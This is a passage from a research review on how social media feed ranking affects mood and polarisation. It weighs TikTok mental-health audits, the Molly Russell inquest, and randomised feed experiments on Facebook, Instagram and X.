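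A chronological feed would be a poor baseline for TikTok because its feed hardly depends on whom a user follows. Researchers instead compare accounts that linger on sad videos with accounts that don't. This comparison measures how strongly the feed responds to lingering, but it can't show whether ranking makes the average user's feed sadder.

### Automated thirteen-year-olds

For *Driven Into the Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International and its technical partners registered 40 automated accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States and Kenya. Each account watched TikTok for about an hour a day over ten days. Some rewatched any video whose description contained a term linked to mental health, some rewatched only videos on subjects such as pets and travel, and some rewatched both kinds. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts, which left 31 to analyse.

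In the American accounts that showed an interest only in mental health, such videos peaked at 40% to 55% of the feed between the fifth and eighth days. In the American accounts that rewatched both kinds, their share stayed below 1%. This matters because few real teenagers watch only sad videos. But the result may exaggerate how much other interests protect teenagers, since the mixed accounts responded to three times as many general terms as mental health terms.

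Reviewers then judged 540 videos from the accounts focused on mental health. The share they called potentially harmful rose from 17% on the first day to 44% on the tenth. Their definition was broad, and nearly half of the flagged videos showed people describing their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. About one in seven glamorised or trivialised such suffering, discussed plans for self-harm or suicide, or encouraged them. Amnesty was concerned about the accumulation of these videos, which seems fair, since watching twenty honest accounts of depression in a row is very different from watching one.

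Halfway through the test, one group of accounts began rewatching only videos with terms that suggested overt depression or self-harm. The share of mental health videos then fell in the American accounts, although a feed that always led viewers towards darker material should have shown them more of it. For most of these accounts, under 1% of recommended videos had the darker terms, so they had little left to rewatch. The test would have missed dark videos with innocuous descriptions.

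Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports a second round of tests, done in France in July and August 2025. A researcher manually ran three accounts, again registered as 13-year-olds, watching anything about sadness or mental health twice and skipping the rest. Within twenty minutes, mental health videos almost filled the feeds, and up to half of the videos were sad or depressive. Within three hours, all three accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

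Amnesty's partners then gave copies of one account's viewing history to new automated accounts. When sad videos that the original account had watched made up 4.9% of the history, almost 13% of the next recommendations were sad videos. When they made up 7.6%, the share of recommendations rose to 16%. The original account had skipped most other videos, so its few sad ones, like the student's two videos, took up far more of its viewing time than their number suggests. This makes the jumps less surprising. The feed responded less to videos about self-harm and suicide, though accounts that had watched them still received more of them. TikTok's rules against such material may explain the difference.

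Sad videos in this test had fewer views and comments than harmless ones, yet TikTok recommended them. This fits the idea that despair can spread without provoking replies. But Amnesty compared total comments rather than comments per view, so viewers of the sad videos may have been just as likely to comment.

TikTok answered Amnesty's 2023 questions with a list of measures, including directing some searches to sources of help and letting users refresh their feeds. In its 2024 risk assessment for European regulators, TikTok said it tried to prevent feeds from concentrating on subjects such as sadness, loneliness and hopelessness. Amnesty found no sign of this in the accounts it ran by hand. Amnesty sent TikTok the main French findings before publication and received no reply.

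Amnesty campaigns for tighter regulation of TikTok, so it helps that a university team has found something similar. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new accounts from the University of California, Los Angeles, in the first week of January 2026. On the first day, some accounts searched for expressions of distress and others for help with depression. From then on, each scrolled through 40 videos a day, using a language model to recognise those about mental health.

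| What the account did | Share of its feed about mental health |
|---|---|
| Watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer | about 45% |
| Watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Skipped mental health videos and watched others for longer | 11–13% |

At a 45% share, an account saw about 18 such videos a day. The share then levelled off, whereas it reached 39 out of 40 in the student's imaginary feed. TikTok may disperse these videos deliberately, or it may simply keep trying out other subjects, as recommenders usually do.

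An account's searches made little difference to how many mental health videos it received, but they did affect what those videos contained. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had searched for distress received more potentially harmful ones. Even the accounts that had searched for help received some videos about suicide or self-harm. Most of the "potentially harmful" videos were milder, though. The largest groups were amateur self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", meaning relentless cheerfulness that dismisses distress, and neither is despair. The model's labels were also rough. When checked against one person's judgement of 100 videos, they scored only 65% for spotting harmful ones, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

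Jamie and colleagues argue that a single mental health search has a lasting effect on recommendations, because even accounts that skipped mental health videos kept receiving them. But every account had made such a search, so we don't know what a new account would have seen without one. Amnesty's 2023 accounts with only general interests saw a far smaller share of these videos, at most about 4%, which gives the argument some support. However, Amnesty collected its data three years earlier and counted terms in video descriptions rather than judging the videos themselves.

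### What real people saw

Automated accounts follow fixed rules, so records from real users give a better picture of how feeds respond to ordinary behaviour. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) carries a *Washington Post* analysis of 14.8 million videos that TikTok had shown to nearly 900 Americans. For each mental health video that a user watched or skipped, the *Post* compared how many videos on the topic appeared among the 50 before it and the 50 after it. On average, it took 2.2 skips to undo the effect of watching one mental health video, compared with 1.3 for a video about cats or politics.

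TikTok called the method incomplete and said it doesn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works." The objection has some force, because the same woman might also search for videos about depression on a bad night, and the analysis would attribute the result to what she watched. The category was also broad, including ADHD and autism. One user credits those videos with leading her to a diagnosis that changed her life, and her only complaint is that she can't get rid of them now.

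Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the *Post* on a parallel project, suggests that the topic may persist in feeds because people want it only sometimes. A student in Manila with bipolar disorder told Amnesty International that he wanted videos about anxiety on anxious days, but TikTok kept showing him depressing ones when he was happy.

Across all users, harmful videos seem fairly rare. Analysis & Numbers' *What the Tech Giants don’t want you to know* (2025), a study for the Danish government, used records donated by 219 people with a median age of 20. Its analysts judged about 2% of a sample of 1,000 TikTok videos potentially harmful in themselves. The donors saw an average of 381 videos a day, so 2% would be about eight a day. The definition of harmful also covered violence and bigotry, so videos of despair were presumably rarer.

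This average is compatible with a few very bleak feeds. If one user in fifty had a feed that was 45% despair and nobody else saw any, despair would make up 0.9% of all videos. To find such users, researchers have to compare vulnerable people with everyone else.

Two studies have done so, though both concern eating and body image rather than despair. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, analysed about a million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to two small groups, 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. Those with eating disorders received over four times as many dieting videos and about 44 times as many that seemed to promote the disorder. The second ratio is so large partly because people without eating disorders received hardly any such videos.

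The other comparison comes from internal research at Meta, which owns Instagram. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* describes the research, which Reuters first reported in October 2025. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then examined a three-month sample of what Instagram had shown them. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of what they saw was "eating disorder adjacent", which included posts that judged people's bodies, compared with 3.3% for the others. A wider set of troubling material, including a category Meta calls "Suffering", made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

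Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences. He added that since July 2025 Meta had halved the age-restricted content teenagers saw on Instagram.

There is strong evidence that lingering on sad or mental health videos on TikTok brings more of them. Two separate groups produced the effect with automated accounts, and real users' records are consistent with it. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the highest figures come from accounts with a single interest. For Instagram, the evidence is only a correlation. There is much less evidence about videos that express outright despair than about mental health videos in general.

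### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. The inquest into her death, which ended in September 2022, gave an unusually detailed view of a teenager's social media activity. Malay Mail (2023) reports that in her last six months she had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide.

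Amnesty International puts that proportion, about 13%, beside the shares it found in its test feeds. The two aren't comparable. If Malay Mail is right, the 13% is a share of the posts Molly reacted to, not of everything Instagram showed her. The share in her whole feed could have been higher or lower.

The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly Russell died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), published by the family's solicitors, Leigh Day, quotes his findings. He found that algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which she had not asked for. Some of the material romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged talking to people who might have helped. He found it likely that the material had contributed to her death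 "in a more than minimal way".

Meta's head of health and wellbeing, Elizabeth Lagone, testified that most of what Molly had seen was safe and argued that people should be able to express themselves, but she apologised for two posts that had broken Instagram's rules. Pinterest's witness, Judson Hoffman, admitted that his site had not been safe when Molly used it.

In October 2022, Walker sent a report, *Molly Russell* (Walker, 2022), to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter, urging a review of the algorithms that choose content. Molly's father later said he was disappointed with the replies.

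The coroner's finding is serious evidence about one death. He heard from witnesses who knew Molly, and from an expert who examined the material and thought it would have made her feel more hopeless. But an inquest can't show how many other depressed teenagers see similar posts and come to no harm. Walker also said only that the posts made Molly's existing depression worse, not that they caused it.

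### Which came first?

Even if sad videos had no effect on anyone's mood, a survey would still find the saddest feeds among the unhappiest teenagers. Depressed teenagers would linger on videos that described how they felt, and TikTok would show them more. This reverse causation could explain every difference between vulnerable users and others in the Meta and eating disorder studies. Causation could also run both ways, with low mood leading someone to linger and the resulting feed lowering her mood further. A single survey could not distinguish this from reverse causation alone.

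Following people over time helps a little in separating cause from effect. *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media* (Arendt, Scherr and Romer, 2019) reports two surveys of the same 729 young American adults, a month apart. Those who had seen self-harm on Instagram by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts in the second. Many had come across it without looking for it, so deliberate searching is a less likely explanation. But someone whose mental health was already declining might linger on such posts before reporting that they felt worse.

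*AutoLike* (2025) summarises a survey of 78 young patients at an Italian eating disorder centre, in which 43% said TikTok had shown them unsolicited videos promoting eating disorders and 59% said TikTok content had lowered their self-esteem. People can report accurately that a video upset them, but it is much harder for them to know how they would have felt six months later without it.

Research on body image suggests that the type of video matters more than the hours spent watching. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of TikTok and eating disorders, cites two pooled analyses, neither of which measured despair. One combined experiments and suggested that idealised bodies do more harm in TikTok videos than in Instagram photographs. The other found no significant link between overall use of short videos and body image.

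A better test would record people's feeds and symptoms over the same period. NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use* describes one on eating disorders, in which participants share their TikTok data every month for six months and answer repeated surveys about their thoughts and behaviour. If their feeds change before their symptoms do, it is less likely that the symptoms changed the feeds, though something else might still explain both.

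Until such results arrive, the claim that despairing feeds leave vulnerable people worse off is plausible but only moderately supported. It is probably true of some people, but nobody has established how many are affected or by how much.

### Sympathy as a reward

The woman who got ten likes instead of five when she complained angrily about the buses learned that anger gets more response. People in distress could learn a similar lesson from kindness. Suppose a boy posts that he is tired and nobody reacts. A week later he posts that he can't see the point of anything, and thirty people send kind messages. He needed those messages. But if they come only when he sounds desperate and stop when he feels better, he has a reason to describe his worst days, perhaps without noticing.

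Shared identity could have a similar effect. A girl who has hidden her illness from everyone she knows may find strangers online who understand it. Their friendship is based on their shared illness, so getting better may feel like leaving them. If the most severe accounts attract the most attention, she may also conclude that her own illness isn't bad enough to deserve help.

This explanation has much less evidence behind it than the equivalent one for outrage. In Brady and colleagues' Twitter data, likes and shares predicted later outrage better than later negativity in general. Its supporters rely mostly on testimony. A young woman in France told Amnesty International that the comments under a sad video were darker than the video, and that some encouraged suicide. Molly Russell's father told the inquest that thousands of likes on despairing posts had helped make them seem normal.

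Studies of the communities themselves describe benefits as well as dangers. Anna Lavis and Rachel Winter (2020), in *#Online harms or benefits?*, examined about 10,000 posts on self-harm from Twitter, Reddit and Instagram and interviewed ten people. They found that peer support was central to these exchanges. Young people who looked for such posts were probably already harming themselves and wanted understanding that they couldn't find elsewhere. Lavis and Winter also saw dangers, but cautioned against assuming that self-harm spreads by contagion.

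People with eating disorders also describe both effects. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, interviewed 17 young people in Britain with experience of disordered eating. They note that TikTok's communities can make such people feel less alone, but its feed may draw them into a spiral of similar videos. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes 31 British adults who looked for recovery and wellbeing content and described getting repetitive videos about weight loss and beauty. Beat, a British eating disorder charity, found that 77% of the people it consulted thought online spaces could be positive, though some of them had received harmful recommendations after using supportive spaces.

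In those last two cases, people complained about the recommender rather than about other members of the community. When someone joins a recovery group, the feed registers an interest in eating disorders and may then show her anything on the subject.

Supportive comments can also help. *The Language of Social Support in Social Media and Its Effect on Suicidal Ideation Risk* (Munmun De Choudhury and Emre Kiciman, 2017) compared similar people who had posted in mental health forums on Reddit. Comments that raised people's self-esteem or made them feel they belonged were associated with a lower risk of later suicidal thoughts. The researchers matched people on what they had written, so unrecorded differences, such as having a supportive family, could explain some of the result.

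The evidence on stories of coping is stronger, because it includes randomised trials. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation and help-seeking attitudes and intentions* (Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022) pooled trials in which people read or watched accounts of someone getting through a suicidal crisis. Among people who were already vulnerable, the stories reduced suicidal thinking by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. The trials found no clear effect on willingness to seek help, and they didn't test a feed that serves dozens of short videos in a row.

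Of the three claims, the claim that communities escalate distress has the least support so far. Some groups probably do, particularly those whose members praise illness itself. But the findings give no reason to think this is typical, and several suggest that members help one another.

A platform that removed everything about these subjects would therefore remove some of the help as well. Meta has already removed such help on a small scale, when it took down two users' Instagram posts for Eating Disorders Awareness Week. One user described having an eating disorder and thanked people for their support, and the other gave advice on how to talk about people who look underweight. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned both removals. In Meta's internal study of teenagers, meanwhile, the company's screening tools missed 98.5% of the posts it thought might be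 unsuitable for them, because it had designed those tools to find posts that broke its rules.

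## What happens to people when their feed is changed?

An experiment can help show whether gloomy feeds make people gloomy or gloomy people end up with gloomy feeds. A platform or research team changes the feeds of some randomly chosen users, leaves everyone else's alone and then compares the two groups. Because the users were chosen at random, their earlier moods can't explain a difference between the groups. Facebook did this in January 2012, and the dispute that followed still affects how researchers run such experiments.

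### Facebook's missing posts

Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock's *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014) describes an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for one week. Facebook withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted when the feed loaded, depending on the user. For control groups, Facebook withheld a similar number of posts at random. A program then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

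People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about ten fewer positive words per ten thousand and four more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote seven fewer negative words per ten thousand and six more positive ones. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what researchers call small. The experimenters argued that even an effect this size would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across all of Facebook.

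The direction of the effect is more interesting than its size. Hiding happy posts didn't cheer users up, which is evidence against the popular theory that other people's holidays and engagements make us miserable by comparison. But the experiment measured the words users wrote, not how they felt. Someone who reads that a friend's dog has died may write "so sad" out of politeness, or put off announcing a promotion. The program also counted angry and sad words together, so we can't tell outrage from despair in the results.

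Facebook hadn't told any of these people about the experiment. The paper argued that they had consented by accepting the company's data policy when they opened their accounts. *Forbes* then reported that the policy had not mentioned research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. The journal published an expression of concern about informed consent and the lack of a way to opt out. Kramer apologised for how the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused.

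The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues defended the experiment in *Nature*. They argued that Facebook changes everyone's feed all the time without asking, and that condemning it for publishing a test would encourage it to keep the next one secret. That is a good argument for publishing, but it doesn't show that asking permission would have been hard. Later teams did ask permission, including one that Hancock himself joined.

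### The 2020 election

Before the 2020 American election, Meta let outside academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. Meta's staff ran the experiments and handled the raw data. In the best-known experiment, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months from late September. The study covered 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram.

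People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook. They saw less uncivil language, but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But by the end of the experiment, their feelings about the two parties, their views on policy and their knowledge of politics hadn't detectably changed.

Other experiments in the project also had no detectable effect on polarisation. One, discussed in the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Another, by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. With samples this large, the experiments would very likely have detected a shift of two degrees on the feeling thermometer.

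Critics have objected to Meta's role and to the timing. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought the research was rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics could analyse only what Meta let them test, and they relied on its staff to tell them what was possible.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised the objection about timing in a September 2024 letter to *Science*. Around election day, Facebook had switched on emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud, and some stayed in place until the following March. Using a separate collection of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news people saw from untrustworthy sources fell by about a quarter. So for more than half of its three months, the experiment seems to have compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less untrustworthy news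 than usual.

Guess and colleagues stood by their findings. They replied that their paper had already warned that the results might differ in another period or with another version of the algorithm.

The random comparison is still sound, but it measures the effect of the feed Facebook had that autumn. The criticism weakens the finding on polarisation less than the finding that ranking kept untrustworthy material down, because the emergency measures targeted falsehoods and not hostility in general. Even so, a null result with a subdued version of the algorithm doesn't show that the ordinary version has no effect on polarisation.

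### Moving the hostile posts

Replacing ranking with date order changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only how many hostile political posts people saw. Their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which Hancock co-authored, is also the source of the earlier figures on reposts per view. The 1,256 participants were American X users who agreed to install a browser extension in the summer of 2024.

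Whenever a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which checked the political ones for eight features, including support for political violence, opposition to working with the other party and a refusal to believe facts that favour it. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. For the first three days, the extension only recorded what people saw. Over the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, which cut their exposure to these posts by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that X had recommended to other people with the same politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

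The table gives the differences from each control group on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects were about the same size for Democrats and Republicans. They are good evidence that hostile posts cause hostility, since participants didn't choose their feeds and 74% noticed no change in their experience of X. The sizes of the effects are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the rise of 2.11 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. If people's ratings had an SD of 20 degrees, as in the earlier example, two degrees would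 be about 0.1 SD.

Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the week's extra warmth with about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes the result look more impressive than it is. Three years of growing dislike have lasted, but nobody knows whether the extra warmth lasted through the next week, as Beckwith acknowledges in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*.

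The results for anger and sadness depend heavily on when people answered. The extension showed its questions in the feed as if they were posts. In the experiment that moved hostile posts down, it asked a question at a point where the control group had just scrolled past a hostile post and the other group had not. The five-point difference in anger is therefore close to an immediate reaction, and shouldn't be taken as a difference in mood over the whole day.

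Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people after the experiment and found no significant effect on emotions. In the preprint, they conclude that the effects were probably short-lived, which is the most likely explanation. But the final survey covered how often people had felt each emotion on social media over the past week, the same week in which the extension had been changing their feeds. Some of the anger may have been real at the time but too slight for people to remember when they rated it on a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time".

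Sadness changed nearly as much as anger, though it is a lower-arousal emotion and might be expected to change less. But this was sadness about hostile politics, and the experiment didn't test posts that express despair.

In the preprint, the changes had no detectable effect on engagement, measured by visits, time spent, likes, reposts and replies. But on average, participants who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they viewed, compared with 0.74% in their control group, and those who saw more reposted 1.07%, compared with 0.52%. A few people who repost constantly can produce gaps like these by chance, but they also make a real effect hard to detect. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. A platform couldn't safely conclude from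 this experiment that calmer feeds leave engagement unchanged.

The participants used X on a computer during an election summer. At least 5% of each person's feed had to be about politics or social issues, which excluded about a quarter of the people screened. People who rarely see such posts would presumably have noticed even less.

### Switching the algorithm on

Everyone in that experiment already used X's ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also studied people who didn't. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between ranked and chronological feeds, and about a quarter of the 4,965 people in the study were using the chronological one. The researchers, who worked independently of X, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

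This amounted to two experiments. In one, some users with chronological feeds switched ranking on while others left it off. In the other, some users with ranked feeds switched ranking off while others kept it on. The table shows the effects in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 (not significant) |
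| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Low wellbeing | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

Among people who started with the chronological feed, 41% of those who switched to the ranked feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who didn't switch. Those who switched were also more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable (25% compared with 20%). Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, but the sample was too small to be sure.

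The researchers also compared the two feeds and found that conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts were only slightly more common in the ranked feed (33.0% against 32.0%). The difference was larger for news outlets, which made up 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one. Political activists and entertainment both had larger shares in the ranked feed.

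Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people follow to explain why switching ranking off did not move them back to the left. Accounts that users discover through the ranked feed, like the man's furious transport campaigners, stay in their feeds when they return to chronological order. People who had switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched, so audits that use a chronological baseline seem to miss some of ranking's effects. Turning ranking off made no significant difference to which kinds of account people followed.

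The figures don't quite prove the explanation, though. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched ranking on followed at least one conservative account, against 8.0% of those who hadn't. That gap of about four percentage points is smaller than the gap of about seven in views of Zelensky, so the posts in the ranked feed probably persuaded some people who never followed anyone new. The researchers also didn't switch ranking on and then off again for the same people. They inferred that the effect would last by looking at other people, who had been using the ranked feed all along.

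The chronological users had also chosen that feed, which X didn't show by default. They were slightly older and better educated, and used X more. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but people who look for a setting may differ in less visible ways, such as wanting more control over what they read. A small sample is unlikely to explain the null result, because the part of the study that tested switching ranking off had about three times as many participants as the other part.

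Gauthier and colleagues measured political opinions and life satisfaction but didn't ask people how angry the feed made them, so none of this is direct evidence about outrage.

### Leaving altogether

People who quit a platform lose their friends' messages, invitations and photos as well as the ranked feed. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited 2,743 people, and the main comparison covered those willing to deactivate for $102 or less.

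Leaving Facebook improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations and freed about an hour a day. It made people less informed about the news and less polarised on policy, but didn't significantly change how they felt about the two parties. Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026) reports that most participants went back afterwards. They used Facebook less than before, which suggests that some had found the break worthwhile.

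Meta's 2020 project included two much larger experiments, one with 19,857 people on Facebook and one with 15,585 on Instagram. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) compared people who left for the six weeks before the election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Facebook effect would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. An earlier paper on the same participants found near-zero effects on affective polarisation.

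Ranking could harm mood by more than the 0.060 SD improvement from quitting. Suppose that a ranked feed lowered someone's mood by 0.10 SD and contact with friends on the same site raised it by 0.04 SD. Quitting would then improve their mood by 0.06 SD, while a better feed might improve it by 0.10 SD. Ranking may also do no harm at all, and the whole benefit of quitting may come from an extra hour of sleep.

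An average this small can also hide larger effects on some people. If 6% of users felt one SD better without Facebook and nobody else felt any different, the average improvement would be 0.06 SD. In analyses they hadn't planned in advance, Allcott and colleagues found that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram one. The Instagram result fits worries about young women and body image, but the experiment didn't show which posts were responsible.

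### Why the results differ

Experts differ on how the reranking experiment fits with earlier, conflicting results on polarisation. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that the experiment appears to contradict the Meta study. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome thinks it helps to reconcile the earlier results, because changing how much people see of each political side often does little, whereas changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect.

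Quattrociocchi's reading is more convincing, because the teams changed different posts. Facebook's chronological feed contained less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy material, and these changes may have had opposite effects. The amount of political content also differed. Posts about politics and social issues made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in Nyhan and colleagues' data, but 32% of what X users saw in the reranking experiment. A third of those posts on X were hostile. Even if a third of the political posts on Facebook had been equally hostile, removing every one would have changed only about 2% of the feed, while the extension used on X changed nearly 10%.

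Showing people more of the other side has also had mixed effects. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that shared messages from the opposing camp, and the Republicans among them became more conservative. Ro'ee Levy (2021) encouraged Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, and they came to feel slightly warmer towards that side. Both count as exposure to the other side, but reading an opposing politician's argument is quite different from reading a report in an opposing newspaper.

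The experiments' different lengths can't explain their conflicting results in any simple way. People felt warmer towards their opponents after one week of seeing fewer hostile posts, but not after three months of a chronological feed on Facebook or seven weeks of either feed on X. Perhaps people react to what they have just read and the effect then fades. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that participants felt worse about the other side straight after reading tweets from Twitter's ranked feed. But Stray and colleagues found a small reduction in polarisation when they tested five alternative ranking systems for up to six months, so such effects needn't fade within weeks.

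Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and dislike of opponents are too rigid to change much in a short time, unlike opinions about current events. Someone may have detested the other party for twenty years but had no opinion of Zelensky until last month. This would explain their own results well, but it makes the two-degree change after one week harder to explain, unless concentrated hostility can shift attitudes that an ordinary feed can't.

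The results also depend on what feed people had before. Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed for years. If ranking had already changed whom they followed and what they thought, turning it off for three months would have little effect, as was the case on X. The accounts people follow may explain less of the result on Facebook, because in 2020 it relied more on friends and family than X does, and people rarely follow relatives because an algorithm suggested them.

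In a commentary on the reranking study, Joshua Tucker and Jennifer Allen warned against expecting any one study to settle the matter: "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok". Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 7/31* names Tucker as a lead investigator on the Meta project.

### One person's feed in everyone's network

None of these experiments can show how people would write if everyone's feed changed, and larger samples don't fix this. Suppose 1,000 people in a town talk about the buses online, and researchers give ten of them a chronological feed. The other 990 still have the ranked feed, and some of them still write furious posts because those get likes. The ten read a different selection of posts from the same 1,000 people. If all 1,000 switched, a woman who posted angrily about a late bus might get five likes instead of ten, and she might write more calmly the next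 time.

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that experiments that measure changes in individual readers' beliefs will miss how ranking alters the supply of misinformation. The comparison group reads the altered supply too, so subtracting one group's results from the other's removes its effect.

Users also influence each other, which can blur the comparison. If one of the ten becomes calmer and posts more politely, her friends in the comparison group read those posts and may become calmer too, making the two groups look more alike than they should. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that each person experiences separately, but can't establish the causes of society-wide outcomes such as polarisation. A further complication is that a feed can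 distort what readers think other people believe without changing the readers' own opinions, as engagement ranking did on Bluesky.

These arguments explain how individual experiments could miss a large effect, but they aren't evidence that there is one. The effect on the whole network could even be smaller than the effect on individuals. If everyone had a chronological feed, publishers might post every ten minutes to stay at the top, and the angriest people might have the most time to do the same.

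Evidence about whole networks is scarce. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) studied Facebook's gradual rollout to American colleges between 2004 and 2006, in which each campus got access all at once. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 SD relative to colleges still waiting for access. Leaving Facebook in 2018 improved individuals' wellbeing by a similar amount, 0.09 SD, so at least in this case the effect on a whole community wasn't many times larger. But Facebook had no news feed for most of the rollout, let alone a ranked one, and the researchers thought the most likely cause was students comparing themselves with each other.

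Australia's government is moving to make chronological feeds the default, which may provide a test of feeds themselves. Hutchinson (2026) suggests in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that other countries may treat this as a trial. The change would affect the rewards for people who post as well as what readers see, which no experiment on scattered volunteers can do. But researchers would have to compare Australia with its own past or with a country like New Zealand, and an election or a bad winter could easily shift the results by two degrees.

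## Can a feed rank differently and keep its users?

People use a platform less when its feed is in date order. The Facebook users who got a chronological feed in 2020 spent about a fifth less time there, and Instagram users about a tenth less. Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and by 2022 they were seeing roughly 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, collects these results. Advertisers pay for users' attention, so a calmer feed seems likely to reduce revenue.

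A platform's income over several years depends less on this month's clicks than on whether people keep coming back, which the industry calls retention. According to Tom Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), executives would generally give up a lot of engagement for better retention. Experiments at YouTube and Facebook suggest why. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen. Facebook removed many of its quality checks from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Companies usually test a ranking change for a week or two before launch, and a test that short would have misled both YouTube and Facebook.

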